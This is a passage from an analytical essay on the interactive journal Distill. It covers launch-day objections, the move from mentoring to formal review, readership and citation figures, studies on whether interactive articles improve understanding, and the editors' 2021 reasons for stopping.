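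Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, thought Distill had already succeeded. When Kent Anderson advised it to become more like a conventional journal, Downes replied that it was "already taken seriously". He had just spent fifteen minutes absorbed in one of its articles, so some readers certainly did take it seriously, but this doesn't show whether hiring committees did.

### The objection about time and web skills

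The main objection on launch day was that researchers lacked the time and skills to make Distill articles. They would have to learn web design, JavaScript libraries and git, the program that tracks changes to files on GitHub. One junior faculty member loved the articles but planned to discourage students from making any unless they were already good at the tools and keen to use them. Another commenter expected the work to fall to miserable graduate students who should be learning to do research.

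Mullenbach was more hopeful and said that moving from PDFs to dynamic web pages "seems easy enough to accomplish". He also suspected that senior researchers would find Distill easier to dismiss, because they had learned many of the concepts long ago.

The Distill team replied that editors would help authors in the short term. Later, it hoped to match machine learning researchers with data visualization people, several of whom volunteered in the same discussion. Eventually, grants might allow research groups to employ a distiller. Another commenter defended the time an article took, arguing that researchers have to digest a subject anyway and that new results are much less predictable.

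People also worried about whether the articles would last. The team said it was looking into projects such as LOCKSS, through which libraries keep copies of journals. On its page for librarians, Distill still says it intends to investigate this, although the Internet Archive does hold copies of the articles.

### How review turned into mentoring

Distill reviewed its earliest articles informally, then adopted a written policy. Under this policy, editors gave authors extensive help because the editors knew that most researchers lacked the design skills for a Distill article. Reviewers and authors discussed problems on GitHub, and authors could share each draft at a password-protected web address to get early comments.

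The editors reported in their 2018 update that helping authors with an article could take 20 to 80 hours. They redesigned diagrams and worked on the writing, and then had to decide whether to accept articles they had helped to make. They called these "paralyzing dual roles", and some authors got slow, indecisive reviews as a result.

In August 2018 Distill dropped the mentorship policy and began considering only complete submissions, as they stood. An editor would first spend one to four weeks deciding whether an article looked suitable, and peer review would take another one to three months. Reviewers used a worksheet to score qualities such as significance, structure and writing style from 1 to 5. One score was for the impact of diagrams, interfaces and "tools for thought", which included new abstractions and better notation. Readers could raise further problems after publication, and if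 the author didn't address a serious one, Distill might show it in the article's margin.

The new policy returned much of the work to authors, whom the launch-day critics had considered the least able to do it. Editors still helped. In *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning*, a January 2020 post about publishing in Distill, Sam Greydanus wrote that the editors had spent a lot of time teaching him the necessary skills. He still had to delete everything and start again a couple of times. He told other authors to expect both the writing and the review to take about twice as long as for a conference paper.

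Greydanus recommended the experience anyway, and said he often learned as much from one Distill paper as from ten conference papers. He described the rewards as becoming a better researcher and making something beautiful, and didn't mention any benefit to his career. He also had reason to view the journal favorably, since he finished his article and later helped write the hiatus notice.

### What the 2018 figures can show

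By August 2018 Distill had published 12 papers, with over a million unique readers and 2.9 million views. Google Scholar listed an average of 23 citations per paper. The editors calculated that this would put Distill in the top 2 percent of journals in a standard index, but called the comparison somewhat unfair, because a journal that publishes very little can more easily publish only papers that people will cite. With 12 papers, one or two popular ones can also raise the average a lot.

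The citations are evidence that other researchers recognized Distill's articles as part of the literature, but they don't show whether any author got a job or a promotion because of an article. The readership is even weaker evidence of the value of having a journal, because Olah's blog had already found a large audience without peer review or a DOI.

### Does interaction help people understand?

Nielsen thought "readers" was no longer a sufficient word for people who would work directly with machine learning models. He expected working this way to build their understanding rapidly, and hoped they might one day do exploratory research inside an article.

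Distill came closest to this with notebooks, web documents containing code that readers could run and change without installing anything. By August 2018, more than 6,000 readers had opened one, about 3 percent of those who had viewed the articles that linked to them. That is a lot of people for a research experiment, but some of them may not have run the code or learned anything from it.

In *Communicating with Interactive Articles* (2020), published in Distill itself, Hohman, Conlen and colleagues reviewed the case for the medium. They drew on more than sixty interactive articles and connected their techniques to research on learning. For instance, people learn better from words and pictures than from words alone, and quizzes can improve recall. These findings support some of the techniques, but they don't show that a whole interactive article teaches more than a good static one. Hohman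 and colleagues conceded that there was little direct evidence on that question.

Other accounts have been less careful. Hohman told Storybench, a site about digital journalism, that the techniques give a "moderate boost in information retention". *ViviDoc* (2026), a paper on producing interactive documents with AI, cites the review among studies that "confirm" significant gains in comprehension.

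Zhao, Michal and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Like a Scientist*, ran a test much closer to Distill's case, using four interactive articles from Google on subjects such as fairness and bias in AI. Their 605 participants used an interactive article, read a PDF version or got no tutorial, and answered questions before and after. On one topic, the interactive group's average score rose from 0.53 to 0.67, but the group without a tutorial also improved, from 0.46 to 0.58. Across all topics, after adjusting for earlier scores, the PDF group finished 0.01 below the interactive group and the group without a tutorial finished 0.04 below. Neither difference was statistically significant.

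Zhao and colleagues still call the interactive articles effective, and suggest that they helped people apply what they had learned to other topics. The interactive group did better on this measure than people without a tutorial, but not significantly better than the PDF readers. One of their tests of transfer is also weak, because it counts similar scores on the assigned topic and on other topics as a success. The interactive group therefore passed the test for language models, even though all three groups had some declines on that topic.

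Experiments on other material are mixed:

- In *Does Interaction Improve Bayesian Reasoning with Visualization?* (2021), people had to work out probabilities from a chart. Making the chart interactive left the share of correct answers nearly the same, and lowered it for one design.
- In *Does Interacting Help Users Better Understand the Structure of Probabilistic Models?* (2022), interaction seemed to help more as the statistical models became more complex. For simpler details, it mostly cost people time.
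- Méndez and Such (2026), in *Scrollytelling as an Alternative Format for Privacy Policies*, tested five formats on 454 people. Readers found a version with animations that advanced as they scrolled more engaging than plain text and less tiring, but understood about as much.

The most encouraging result is in *Explorable Proofs* (Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues, 2026), which used AI to translate written mathematical proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. Readers could then choose a number and see how the proof worked or failed for it. One example is the theorem that x² − 1 is never prime when x is greater than 2. The proof depends on factoring x² − 1 into (x − 1)(x + 1). If the reader sets x to 2, the first factor is 1 and the product is 3, which is prime, so the interface marks the steps that no longer hold.

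People who used this system gave more correct and more detailed answers than people who had the written proof and a chatbot. But the study had only 16 participants, and Kambhamettu and colleagues point out that students had liked an earlier kind of enhanced proof that did not measurably improve comprehension. The earlier proofs were videos, so readers couldn't try their own examples.

Interaction seems to help most when readers need to test cases they couldn't easily work out in their heads, as in the t-SNE playground. Adding a slider to an idea that a paragraph could explain probably teaches very little. Enjoyment still matters for a journal that people read by choice, because a format that attracts more readers to a difficult subject can spread understanding even if each reader learns no more than they would from a PDF.

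### Discoveries and transparency

The founders wrote on Distill's overview page, "New ways of thinking enable new discoveries." The editors' best example was Gabriel Goh's *Why Momentum Really Works*. Momentum speeds up training by making each adjustment to a model keep some of the direction of the previous one. Researchers often analyze it with eigenvalues, numbers that here describe how sharply the error curves in different directions. When Goh turned this way of thinking into an interactive diagram, he saw momentum flatten the range of eigenvalues in ways that surprised him, which revealed gaps in his own understanding.

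This is good evidence that building an explanation can teach the person who builds it. The founders also hoped that new notations would help other people make discoveries. Citations can't show whether this happened, because a researcher may cite an article for its results, its pictures or its explanation of somebody else's idea. Distill also published original research on what happens inside neural networks, but the researchers might have made the same findings with ordinary figures.

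The founders also wanted to make machine learning techniques transparent "so we can understand and safely control how they work". Distill published articles that let readers look inside models, including the handwriting network. But knowing that one memory cell seems to anticipate when the pen will lift isn't enough to change the network's behavior reliably.

An interactive view doesn't always help experts judge a model either. In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* (2024), 18 machine learning experts had to decide whether an AI's classifications were correct. They were right 72.7 percent of the time with fixed explanations and 73.6 percent of the time when they could redirect the model's attention and see a new prediction. When the AI had made a mistake, they did very slightly worse with the interactive version. The experiment was small, covered one task and didn't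 use Distill's articles, but it suggests that letting people manipulate a model is not enough to make the model transparent to them.

### The editors' verdict in 2021

The editors said in the notice that they no longer believed their theory of impact, for much the same reasons Olah gave 80,000 Hours that year. They thought journal status made little difference to most institutions, and that authors needed time and a rare combination of scientific and design skill more than they needed a venue.

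The editors' claim about institutions is a judgment, as they gave no survey of employers and no record of what happened to their authors. Their view still deserves weight, because they had presumably heard from many of those authors and had good reason to hope for a better answer. But four years is a short time to change academic hiring, since a student who began a doctorate when Distill launched might not have applied for a faculty job by the time it stopped.

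The claim about effort has better evidence, including the editors' own hours and Greydanus's account. *Authoring and Publishing Interactive Articles* (Conlen, 2021), a dissertation by one of the review's authors, compares the job to building a website. Authors often have to design and program their diagrams from scratch, and many articles need a whole team. But Conlen also asks why researchers would spend time on an "extra" interactive explanation when their careers depend on publishing more papers. The two obstacles are hard to separate, because whether 100 hours is too much depends partly on what an author gets in return.

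AI may now reduce the effort. In 2026, *ViviDoc* still treats the difficulty of authoring as a severe limit, but it proposes having AI agents do much of the work under human control. Kambhamettu and colleagues likewise used a coding agent to produce the formal proofs behind their interface. Such tools could help with the JavaScript that put off the launch-day critics, though the author would still have to decide what is worth showing.

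The editors' preferred remedy was self-publication. David Ha and his collaborators had used Distill's template to publish an article on its own website, which didn't belong to any one author or institution. Self-publication works for people who already have the skills and an audience, but it does less for newcomers, who might need both mentoring and credit. The editors thought a journal was a poor way to provide mentoring, because authors usually submitted an article after its foundations had been set.

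They also reported that several volunteers had burned out, and blamed this partly on conflicting goals and impossibly high standards. They considered handing Distill to other people, but wanted to preserve its "weird and idiosyncratic vision".

Some readers thought Distill's problem was staffing, and that a journal like it could succeed with at least two full-time editors. A comparison of editing time with output gives this some support. An editor working 1,800 hours a year could spend 80 hours on each of 22 articles, while Distill had published only 12 by August 2018, nearly two years after its first. With two editors, one could also help an author while the other decided whether to accept the article.

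The Alignment Journal, a newer journal for AI alignment research, has taken a step in this direction. It has two managing editors who run operations and strategy, a software lead and a head of operations, while a separate board makes scholarly decisions. Distill would also have needed people with unusual design skills, and training them would at first have taken more time than it saved. Full-time editors might well have prevented the burnout, but authors would still have had to find the 100 hours themselves.
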